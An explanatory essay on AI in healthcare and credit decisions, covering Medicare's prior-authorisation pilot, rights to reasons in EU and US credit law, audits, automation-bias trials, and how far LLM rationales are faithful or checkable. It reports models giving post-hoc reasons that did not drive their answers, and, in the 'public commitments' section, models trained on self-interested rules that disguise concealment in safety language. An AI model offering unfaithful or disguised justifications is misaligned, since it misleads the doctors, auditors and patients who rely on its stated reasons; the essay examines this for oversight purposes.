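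Changes in how much care people receive are just as ambiguous. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%.

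The drop in injections was about 21% in the first three months and 9% in the next three, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, which cites the university's summary. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no real drop, which is good evidence that the approval requirement caused the reductions. Neprash said the study could not yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

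Successful appeals seem more informative because somebody has looked at the case again. WISeR has no published overall reversal rate, but there are figures for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that these plans wholly or partly refused 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

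The insurers thus reversed about 10% of all their refusals. If every unappealed refusal was correct, roughly that share of refusals were mistaken. If the unappealed refusals were as weak as the appealed ones, the share could be above 80%. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some appeals succeed only after the doctor sends new documents.

An eventual reversal rate for WISeR will also leave out patients who give up after the first refusal. According to CMS, patients and doctors can appeal a denied claim if the treatment has gone ahead, but a patient who gives up after the first refusal has no claim to appeal.

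The time a reviewer spends on each case is a more direct measure. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a way of handling simple claims, and said it did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. Nobody can weigh a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, but the figure is not evidence about the WISeR companies, which work under different rules.

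CMS could use staffing records to calculate the most time that WISeR reviewers could have spent on each refusal, on average, by dividing total clinician hours by the number of refusals. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 20,000 refusals, the work would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly three months for six full-time clinicians. If they spent one minute on each, a single clinician could do it in less than three months.

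Reviewers need more than time to judge independently. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's recommendation, especially under a heavy workload. EFF argues that a reviewer needs both enough time and the authority to overrule the AI system. CMS could test whether reviews are independent by inserting some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would also be a good way to find out whether a model's written reasons help or mislead reviewers.

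### A right to reasons in European credit law

Article 18(8) of the EU Consumer Credit Directive gives a consumer the right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether she can repay. As part of this right, she is entitled to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also state her own view and ask the lender to review the decision. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

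Górski argues that a lender owes a refused applicant a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. Developers created methods such as LIME and SHAP to improve their models, and consumers often can't use the results. For example, a woman might learn that her age of 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, but not whether the lender is allowed to consider her age or what she could do about it.

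Górski's argument rests on the distinction between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge must set out the facts and the applicable law and show how her ruling follows from them, but nobody expects her to describe which of her neurons fired. Górski wants a lender to justify a refusal in the same way, by setting out the facts of the application, the relevant law and contract terms, and the argument that connects them to the decision.

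Suppose the lender writes that the applicant earns €2,400 a month, that her existing repayments are €1,100, and that it does not lend to people whose repayments exceed 40% of their income. Hers are 46%. If she paid off a €200-a-month loan last month, she can reply that the correct figure is 37.5%. This justification gives her something to check and a way to change the result.

The directive also limits what can count as a good reason. Under Article 18(3), lenders must rely on relevant, accurate information about a consumer's financial circumstances that is necessary and proportionate. A lender that refused the woman because her friends had unpaid debts would have trouble meeting this standard. But the directive does not specify whether the cut-off should be 40% or 45%, so even a full legal justification may depend on a figure the lender chose.

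The text of Article 18(8) supports Górski less than the policy argument does. It refers to an explanation, and "effects on the decision" could mean only how much the score counted. Górski acknowledges that other writers have called similar readings of EU law "creative". Courts in Amsterdam and Austria have required companies to disclose only the general weights their systems give to different factors, under similar wording in the EU's data protection law. In *SCHUFA*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, also wanted companies to give reasons for the particular result.

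The Court of Justice addressed that wording in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The ruling supports Górski's complaint about technical detail but does not go as far as his conclusion, because a company can tell someone what would have changed its decision without showing that the decision was right.

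Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people seriously affected by certain high-risk AI systems the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

US law more clearly requires lenders to give the reasons that actually led to a decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons specifically. These reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

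According to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2023 that lenders using AI could not choose reasons from a sample checklist unless those reasons were specific and accurate. The Bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons is in Regulation B, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

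The duty protects applicants from invented reasons, but not necessarily from bad ones. Telling Sam only that he had missed the lender's qualifying credit score would not be specific enough. But if the lender refused him because his debts were too high for his income, it could comply by telling him so. The notice would not have to show that the lender's debt limit was sensible or that it used the same limit for white applicants, although the same Act separately forbids racial discrimination. A lender that followed Górski's proposal would have to defend the limit, but it might offer a good reason that had played no part in the decision. Applicants would be better protected if the lender had to give its actual reasons and show that they were good.

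Using AI agents makes the actual reasons for a decision harder to find. Guda and colleagues describe systems in which one agent retrieves documents, another reasons about them and a third combines the results. A lender using such a system has to know which document contributed which factor to a refusal. In the financial deployment they studied, no standard agent software produced an adequate record for each decision, so the developers had to record the messages between agents.

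### Deference to an audit

Giving every case a careful human review would be expensive. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a different role for people when US government agencies use AI. Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would check that an agency had audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would defer to agencies that had done this properly. Because one evaluation can support many decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

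The agency would have to keep a file on each important system, covering its purpose, data, test results and monitoring, with separate results for different groups of people. The file would also record what discretion human reviewers have and whether they use it. With such a file for WISeR, a court or a member of Congress could have seen before the launch that Innovaccer had not fully tested its software, and could have learned later how often clinicians overruled the AI systems.

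An audit is much weaker evidence about one person's case. It measures how often the system is wrong but cannot identify which refusals were mistaken, so a court that considered only the audit would rule against everyone the system had wrongly refused. A more accurate system would wrongly refuse fewer people, but the court would still rule against those it did.

Besides an audit, Caputo wants agencies to give claimants individual explanations, based on the case record and the criteria applied, that reflect the actual reasons for a refusal. If a company refused Curry's injection because a note was missing, such an explanation would let his clinic supply the note. But if the reviewer had read the whole record and underrated his pain, Curry would need another clinician to reconsider the judgement, even if the system had done well in its audit.

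## Whether written reasons show that a recommendation is correct

An agent built on a language model can write reasons for any recommendation within seconds, including a wrong one. An insurer could attach such reasons to every refusal, and a doctor could read them before signing a prescription. On one view, the reasons are worthless unless they are faithful, meaning that they state what actually led the model to its recommendation. Defenders of justifiability reply that a sound argument for a treatment shows that the treatment is right, wherever the argument came from.

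A comparison in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) helps explain the demand for faithfulness. A medical student has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. She will often be right, but she will miss a diagnosis that depends on a subtle finding in a heart tracing. If she can also make up a plausible explanation for each case afterwards, her teachers may not notice the problem until she misses such a diagnosis.

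A doctor could check an AI's argument for prescribing an opioid without asking how the AI came up with it, just as mathematicians check proofs. Unlike a valid proof, though, a good argument for a drug can fail because of a fact it leaves out.

### Removing one concept at a time

Bolla and colleagues tested whether the reasons that models give are the ones that matter to their answers. They put 150 questions from a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam to six language models. Each model chose one of five answers and listed the clinical concepts behind its choice. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as causal. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts that pass this test:

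CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here q is the question, m is the model, C is the set of concepts the model cited, and A is its answer. A score of 1 means that removing any one of the concepts would change the answer, and 0 means that removing any one of them would not.

One question concerned a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The model GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would probably find a low level of parathyroid hormone, because the girl had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts:

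| Cited concept | Did removing it change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Abnormal features present from birth | No |
| Heart abnormalities | Yes |
| The mother's substance use | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Yes |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Yes |

Three of the five concepts changed the answer when removed, so the score was 0.60, well above the average. Across all six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared less than 9% of their cited concepts.

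Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and then cite plausible concepts that had little influence on the answer. They therefore advise clinicians to treat a rationale as a hypothesis about the model's reasoning. They also warn against trusting an answer just because a model repeats it or several models agree on it.

### What a low score can mean

The measure assumes that removing a reason the model used will change its conclusion. This is false whenever several reasons are each enough on their own. Suppose a model concludes that a woman is pregnant because her blood test is positive, an ultrasound scan shows a fetus and her doctor can hear its heartbeat. If any one of these reasons is removed, the other two are still enough to show that she is pregnant. The score is therefore 0 out of 3, although every reason is excellent and the model may have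 used them all.

Exam questions are likely to contain redundant clues, because their writers include several that point to the intended answer. The clearest cases should then get the lowest scores, and they roughly did. The model MiniMax scored 0.035 on the questions most of the models got right and 0.382 on the hardest. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can hide a concept's influence, and suggest removing several concepts together. If the answer about the pregnancy changed only when all three findings were removed, the rationale would be faithful after all.

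The score can also be too high if the model changes its answer because removing a phrase left a question that makes little sense. In the newborn's case, two of the three concepts that counted as causal, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, are the model's own conclusions. The published summary of the case mentions neither among the girl's symptoms, so it is unclear how they were removed from the question.

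Chance is another possible explanation. When the researchers asked each question ten times, the models gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of runs on average, depending on the model. If a model gives its usual answer nine times out of ten, two runs will differ almost a fifth of the time even when nothing is removed. Bolla and colleagues do not report a comparison in which they asked again without removing anything, so some of the 23.3% may be random variation. This would also help explain why wrong answers had higher scores, since models tend to answer less consistently on questions that are difficult for them. Rewording the newborn's case while keeping the clinical facts the same changed the model's answer in one of three attempts.

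The low overlap between models is weak evidence too. Two lists of five concepts with one in common overlap by 11% (one out of nine), so a figure under 9% means that most pairs had no concepts in common. But a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% from one run to the next. Either the models' reasons change constantly, or the measure counts "cleft palate" and "facial abnormalities" as different reasons. Either way, the figure doesn't show much about whether two models reason differently.

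None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, and the best got 87% of the questions right. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that rationales are faithful, but it does not show how often newer models cite reasons that made no difference to their answers.

Even a better measure of faithfulness would not show whether the cited reasons are good ones. Removing the newborn's facial features left the answer unchanged, and so did removing her mother's substance use, so the score treats the two concepts alike. But a small jaw and a cleft palate are evidence for DiGeorge syndrome, while the mother's drinking is not. A model that recommended palliative care because a patient liked badminton, and stated that reason, would be giving a perfectly faithful explanation with a bad reason in it. A doctor deciding about one patient needs to know whether the reasons are good. Faithfulness matters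 when she wants to predict how the system will handle the next patient, whose case may not fit any shortcut the system uses.

### A reliable system against one that argues

If a sound argument justifies a recommendation no matter where the argument came from, it should sometimes outweigh a better test record. Of the two systems compared earlier, system A is right 99% of the time, while system B is right 80% of the time but gives arguments. Defenders of justifiability accept that a plausible but fallacious argument from B may convince the doctor, but they argue that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than in their own, which is why journals use peer review.

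The following calculation of how good the doctor would have to be at this is not part of the published argument. It assumes that there are two options and that the systems err independently. A is right and B wrong in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of cases, and B is right and A wrong in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%. When they disagree, the odds therefore favour A by 24.75 to 1.

The doctor now reads B's argument and finds it sound. How much this should change her view depends on how much more likely B's arguments are to look sound when B is right than when B is wrong. She can divide the odds in favour of A by the ratio of those two probabilities.

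| How many times likelier the argument is to look sound when B is right | Odds after reading it | Chance that B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.75 to 1 for A | 4% |
| 3 | 8.25 to 1 for A | 11% |
| 24.75 | Even | 50% |
| 30 | 1.2 to 1 for B | 55% |

The ratio must be at least about 25 for the argument to change which recommendation she should follow. Even if every argument for a right answer looked sound to her, no more than 4% of the arguments for wrong answers could look sound. With a ratio of 3 she should still follow A, although an 11% chance that A is wrong might be a good reason to order another test before doing anything irreversible.

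The assumptions matter less than one might expect. If B were right every time A was wrong, the odds would still favour A by 20 to 1. If B were right in only half of those cases, the odds would rise to 39 to 1, because the two systems would tend to fail on the same patients.

A fact the doctor can check may be far more informative than her impression of the whole argument. In the earlier example, the drug allergy was about 400 times more likely to be present when the more reliable system was wrong than when it was right, and the doctor could confirm the allergy without judging the rest of the argument.

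### Trials of wrong advice

Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors can reach a ratio anywhere near 25. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

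Those physicians scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who saw the recommendations without planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

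The physicians also had to give their own reasons. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a scoring system that awarded points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis. The wrong advice still lowered the physicians' scores.

This trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it cannot show whether reasons made the wrong advice more persuasive. Doctors may defer even when the advice is little more than a label. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review describes it as plausible that fluent text makes deference worse, but reports finding no direct test of this.

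*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reasons. The researchers randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups to diagnose 20 cases. One group worked without AI. Of the other three, one saw a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses from GPT-4, and one saw a single GPT-4 diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

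The step-by-step reasoning worked best, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI and by 7.2 points over the group that saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to overrule the model.

The more detailed figures give only limited support to this interpretation. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30.4% of the cases it got wrong. The group with little or no explanation did so in 25.0% or 30.6% of such cases, depending on whether the brief text with the diagnosis was correct. The reasoning did much better than the list of five diagnoses, but hardly better than little or no explanation.

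When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was faulty, so they do not seem to have judged the diagnosis by the quality of the reasoning. Some of the benefit of showing them reasoning may have come from more accurate diagnoses, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The group shown reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this.

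Other studies suggest that explanations make people more willing to accept advice without making them much better at rejecting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

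In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer and then its written reasoning. When the answer was biased, the reasoning did not reduce the harm, but the estimate is extremely imprecise.

Patients may be easier to persuade than doctors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations made lay people defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. A patient is therefore a poor judge of the medical part of a rationale, but she can still correct what it assumes about her wishes, as Alice did when she wanted to live until her granddaughter's birth.

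### How much weight the reasons can bear

By a rough estimate from Spitzer and colleagues' figures, radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with right diagnoses about three times as often as with wrong ones. This ratio probably exaggerates what the reasoning contributed, because the radiologists would have reached many of the right diagnoses without it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct estimate in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answers with the medical sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

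Three physicians rated the sources for 192 of the questions. The published percentages imply that at least two of them saw support for 143 of the system's 168 correct answers and 11 of its 24 wrong ones. Apparent support was about 1.9 times as likely when the answer was right as when it was wrong. A lack of support was more informative, since it was about 3.6 times as likely when the answer was wrong. Sources are only one part of an argument, and 24 wrong answers is a small sample, but a ratio of 1.9 is far below 25.

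A ratio of 1.9 could still be enough to decide between two systems that are similarly reliable. If A were right 85% of the time rather than 99%, the odds in a disagreement would favour A by only 1.4 to 1, and a ratio of 1.9 for B would make B more likely to be right. Written reasons are therefore most useful when the test records do not clearly favour one answer. They are a weak ground for overruling a system that is nearly always right, unless they point to something the doctor can verify.

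Chanda and colleagues also looked at cases where a physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The study did not randomly assign supportive sources, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see support, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

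A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 voice consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In a randomly chosen set of these consultations, the doctor saw the AI system's suggestions and brief rationales. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not, after adjustment.

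The difference of 17 points is a better measure of the possible harm than the 55.8%, and it was not statistically significant. The suggestions also made doctors 12.3 points more likely to include the right diagnosis among their top three. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a similar pattern. Pathologists' final diagnoses matched a wrong AI output 93 times, but in 81 of those cases they had already been wrong without it.

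Doctors can sometimes improve on bad advice by thinking about the patient again. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When physicians saw a single recommended treatment, experts rated 56.3% of their choices optimal. That figure would have been only 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation.

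When the AI's advice was poor, physicians who saw it often chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better. Physicians without AI chose optimally 47.1% of the time, so the advice may have helped, though the difference was not statistically significant. One participant wrote that the AI made them spend more time on the patient because they felt someone was watching.

An outside warning can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other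 half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A hospital that shows doctors a rationale could add a similar signal, but the signal would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

### Rationales as public commitments

An institution may have reason to record an AI system's rationale even if such rationales are often unfaithful and readers are not very good at judging them. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) describes accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum judges the account because it cannot observe what anyone was thinking. The paper proposes that auditors treat an AI system as a "proxy actor" and its rationale as the account, without implying that the system is a person or bears any blame.

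They argue that even a rationale written after the fact shows which norms the model appeals to, and that auditors can trace these norms back to its training. To test this, they trained two versions of each of three fairly small models, one on ordinary rules of fairness and the other on rules that favoured self-interest. They also wrote 100 dilemmas. In some, an assistant discovers that its user is hiding something like an addiction from a partner, and must either keep the secret or reveal it.

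Justifications from the original models tended to cite safety and openness. Those from models trained on the self-interested rules presented concealment as a way to protect the user or avoid unpleasant consequences. Instructions in the prompt could bring out or suppress this style of justification.

A hospital could use rationales in the same way. If an agent used to justify opioid prescriptions by the failure of milder drugs, and after an update began to cite shorter appointments, reviewers would have good reason to examine the update, even without knowing whether any single rationale was faithful. But the prescriptions could also change while the stated reasons stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues found that the models trained on self-interested rules sometimes used the language of safety, such as "setting boundaries", to defend keeping a secret. An auditor therefore has to compare what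 the agent writes with what it does.

A published reason can also commit the institution that adopts it to treating similar cases alike. If a hospital tells a patient that it lowered her dose because her kidneys work poorly, other patients with equally poor kidney function can expect a lower dose too, unless the hospital can point to a relevant difference. A bank that refuses Sam a loan because his credit score is below 720 has to explain why it accepted a white applicant with a score of 700. The bank is committed to its stated reason even if the model never used it, because the people who issued the refusal letter can be asked to defend it.

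Faithfulness still matters. A lender that replaced its actual reasons with others would break American credit law, even if the substitutes were sound. A commitment also covers future cases, and if the stated reason had no influence on the model, the hospital has no assurance that the next patient with poor kidney function will get the lower dose.

An auditor could check this by rerunning the first patient's record with normal kidney function. If the dose stays low, the auditor faces the same ambiguity as Bolla and colleagues, because kidney function may have made no difference, or another reason may have been enough to keep the dose low. But here the auditor can ask the hospital what the other reason was and test it on the next patient's record.

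## How far clinical recommendations can be checked against evidence and guidelines

Readers often struggle to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one, but they can check a clinical argument against evidence from outside the model. The usual standard is a clinical practice guideline, a set of recommendations that an expert panel draws from published research. However, a guideline covers a type of patient, and a recommendation for one person also depends on facts about that person that no guideline contains.

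### Six claims in one recommendation

Suppose an agent recommends 81 mg of aspirin a day for Nadia, who is 13 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure. The aim is to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that raises blood pressure and can damage organs. The recommendation depends on six claims:

| Claim | In Nadia's case | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's facts | She is 13 weeks pregnant, had several high readings and is not allergic to aspirin | Look at the scan and the chart, and ask her |
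| The diagnosis | Her blood pressure is always high, not just when she is nervous at the clinic | Measure it at home |
| The guideline's rule | The guideline recommends low-dose aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia | Read the passage |
| Whether the rule covers her | It applies to pregnant women with high blood pressure, and nothing excludes her | Compare its conditions with her facts |
| Benefit and harm | The lower risk of pre-eclampsia outweighs the risk of bleeding | Find trials of similar women |
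| Her preference | She would rather take a daily tablet than accept the higher risk | Ask her |

Checking the fifth claim requires numbers. Suppose 20 of 100 women like Nadia would develop pre-eclampsia without aspirin, and 17 would with it. The drug would prevent 3 cases, but all 100 women would take it for months, and a few might bleed more easily. The guideline's panel has weighed such figures for women in general, but Nadia's risks could be higher or lower.

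A recommendation that depends on six claims is less certain than any one of them. If the claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is about 74% (0.95⁶). Being certain of one, such as the guideline's rule, would raise this only to about 77%.

### Checking the rule by quotation

An AI system can quote the guideline passage behind each claim, so that a doctor can check the claim without searching a long document. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well 14 language models do this. The test used four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association, and GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions that the guidelines answer. One model selected the relevant sections for each question in advance, so all 14 worked from the same text.

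Each model had to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. A language model picked out the sentences that made a checkable claim, and software tested whether each had a citation and whether the quoted words appeared in the cited section. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then read the question, the claim and the quotation, and rated the claim as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. The table gives results for five of the models as percentages of all the claims each one made. For the last column, the judge searched the guideline sections for evidence that the quotations had left out.

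| Model | Had an exact quotation | Quotation gave full support | Full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5's quotations were accurate but often incomplete. One of its answers recommended counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting date. It also began at the words "should be counseled", so a doctor could not tell which patients the rule covers. The quotation would therefore not support the fourth claim in Nadia's case. It would also show that the guideline recommends discussing aspirin with patients, so an agent that simply prescribes it overstates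 the rule.

Of the 401 quoted claims from Opus 5 that lacked full support, 347 included details, such as the starting date, that the quotations didn't support. Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the model had read, so the main problem was incomplete quotation rather than invention. Across all 14 models, only two of roughly 7,000 claims with exact quotations contradicted their source.

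The judge seems reliable at this narrow task. Two of the researchers rated 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it about as well as with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 and 0.86 between the judge and each researcher, and 0.85 between the two researchers. Two other judge models agreed less well with DeepSeek, at 0.79 and 0.65.

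Zhang and colleagues emphasise that a fully supported claim can still be wrong, for instance if the guideline is out of date. Their questions also suited the method, since each had an answer in the guidelines.

### Turning guidelines into rules

Even a complete quotation leaves the doctor to work out whether the rule covers her patient. VerClin, a system that Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, does part of this with a program. A language model first rewrites each guideline as conditions that the program can evaluate. The aspirin rule might become:

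(pregnant **and** high blood pressure) → discuss low-dose aspirin, **unless** allergic to aspirin

The part before the arrow is the trigger, and the part after "unless" is an exclusion. The model also labels triggers as strong, moderate or weak, and gives each guideline a priority from critical to low based on risk.

A language model then turns the patient's conversation into separate facts, each tied to the words that support it. The program marks every condition as true, false, both (if the evidence conflicts) or unknown. When an unknown condition could change the result, a language model judges it from the same evidence and the program runs again.

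The "unknown" label prevents the program from treating missing information as a "no". But VerClin still applies a rule when an exclusion is unknown. If nobody had asked Nadia about allergies, the aspirin guideline would still match. A hospital that wanted to approve prescriptions this way would need a stricter system that abstains when inputs are missing.

Other language models, acting as specialists, next consider whether each matched guideline fits the case, and VerClin keeps it if at least one of them accepts it. GPT-5.2 then writes the answer. It receives the guidelines in order of this number, lowest first:

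position = 1 + priority rank + trigger rank

Fan and colleagues imagine a 52-year-old man with chest tightness and a sore calf after a 13-hour flight. His first heart tests are fairly reassuring, so a model that looked only for the most likely explanation might send him home. But the flight and the sore calf are weak signs of a blood clot in the lung, which could kill him. The position of each piece of guidance is 1 plus its priority rank, from 0 for critical to 3 for low, plus its trigger rank, from 0 for strong to 2 for weak. If guidance on clots is critical but has a weak trigger, its position is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, ahead of low-priority advice with a strong trigger, at 1 + 3 + 0 = 4.

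VerClin does not check the finished answer. GPT-5.2 is instructed to include the accepted guidance, but it could still omit or misstate some of it.

### What the benchmark scores show

Fan and colleagues tested VerClin on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark. Responses gain or lose points according to a list of criteria for each conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 37.64 at its default setting and 40.35 when it reasoned for longer. Giving it the five most relevant guideline passages raised the score to 45.71, and using VerClin raised it to 50.44. VerClin also scored higher than the five-passage method on questions from clinicians (74.38 versus 69.89), but the two methods tied on a third benchmark.

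A higher rubric score doesn't prove that the medical advice is correct. An answer about Nadia could earn nearly all the points by giving the correct dose, a clear explanation and advice on measuring her blood pressure, yet miss an allergy that rules out aspirin. VerClin's largest advantage on HealthBench Hard was in completeness, which is useful but doesn't show that it made fewer dangerous mistakes.

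The "guidelines" in these tests also came from the benchmarks. For HealthBench, Fan and colleagues extracted them from the rubrics of other HealthBench questions, so VerClin may have benefited from information about what the rubric writers tend to reward. The version with five passages used the same material, so this benefit does not explain VerClin's lead over it. Both might score lower with published guidelines.

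Fan and colleagues also corrected the rules after studying failures on the benchmarks, and they describe the results as fitted to those benchmarks. Without the corrections, the score on clinicians' questions fell to 69.45, slightly below the 69.89 for the five passages, so the whole lead may depend on the fitting, at least on that benchmark. They did not evaluate errors in the rules themselves, which a hospital would most want to know about.

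A model can score well without seeing most of a case. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave GPT-5 only the opening words of a case and asked how to manage it. After reading about 40 words, it earned at least 80% of the points on four of five questions. They suggest that the questions may have contained key details and that the rubrics may reward good guesses. From the opening words alone, GPT-5 could not have known whether something later in the case made the treatment unsafe.

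### Checking the diagnosis and testing exclusions

A correctly applied rule still gives the wrong treatment if the diagnosis is wrong. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) checks the diagnosis by listing what a model must do before settling on one. Its profile of each disease covers the findings for and against it, similar diseases to rule out and essential tests. Each item creates an obligation, which the system marks as satisfied, unresolved or violated. If a model diagnosed lasting high blood pressure from a single clinic visit when the patient was nervous, the obligation to measure blood pressure elsewhere would be unresolved.

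Cao and Chen tested models on 188 complex lung cases in which information arrived in stages. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.30 when it relied on its own earlier lists of possible diagnoses and tests, and 0.88 when it had specialists' lists. Some of this gain is unsurprising because the specialists' lists probably included the right diagnosis. Still, the gap suggests that many wrong treatments result from errors made before anyone consults a treatment guideline.

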